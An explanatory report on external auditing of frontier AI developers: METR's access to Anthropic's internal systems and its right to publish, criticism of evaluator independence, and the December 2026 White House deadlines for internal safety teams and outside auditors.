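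METR had better terms for the November review. Anthropic shared extensive private data. It could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and office space. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

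Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several organisations access to internal processes, systems and data. Whether this is white-box access depends on what the risk team itself can use. To repeat an internal audit, an evaluator would need to run the model, record its activations, and either use the developer's SAEs or NLAs or train new ones. Six people would also have to choose carefully what to repeat.

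Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared evaluators in this position to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Critics doubt that such evaluators can hold a developer to account. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to employees of AI companies, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. The comparison with banks is weak on the last point, since a bank can't dismiss its regulator. But METR's social ties did not stop it from being quite critical in its October review, which Anthropic could have blocked.

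On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

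As reported, the commitments set deadlines but don't specify how much access auditors must get. The first deadline falls a month before the standards are due, and a company could apparently meet it by hiring a firm that reads its documents and tests the finished model from outside. Such an auditor could confirm that the developer had run its probes, but would have to trust the developer's account of the results.
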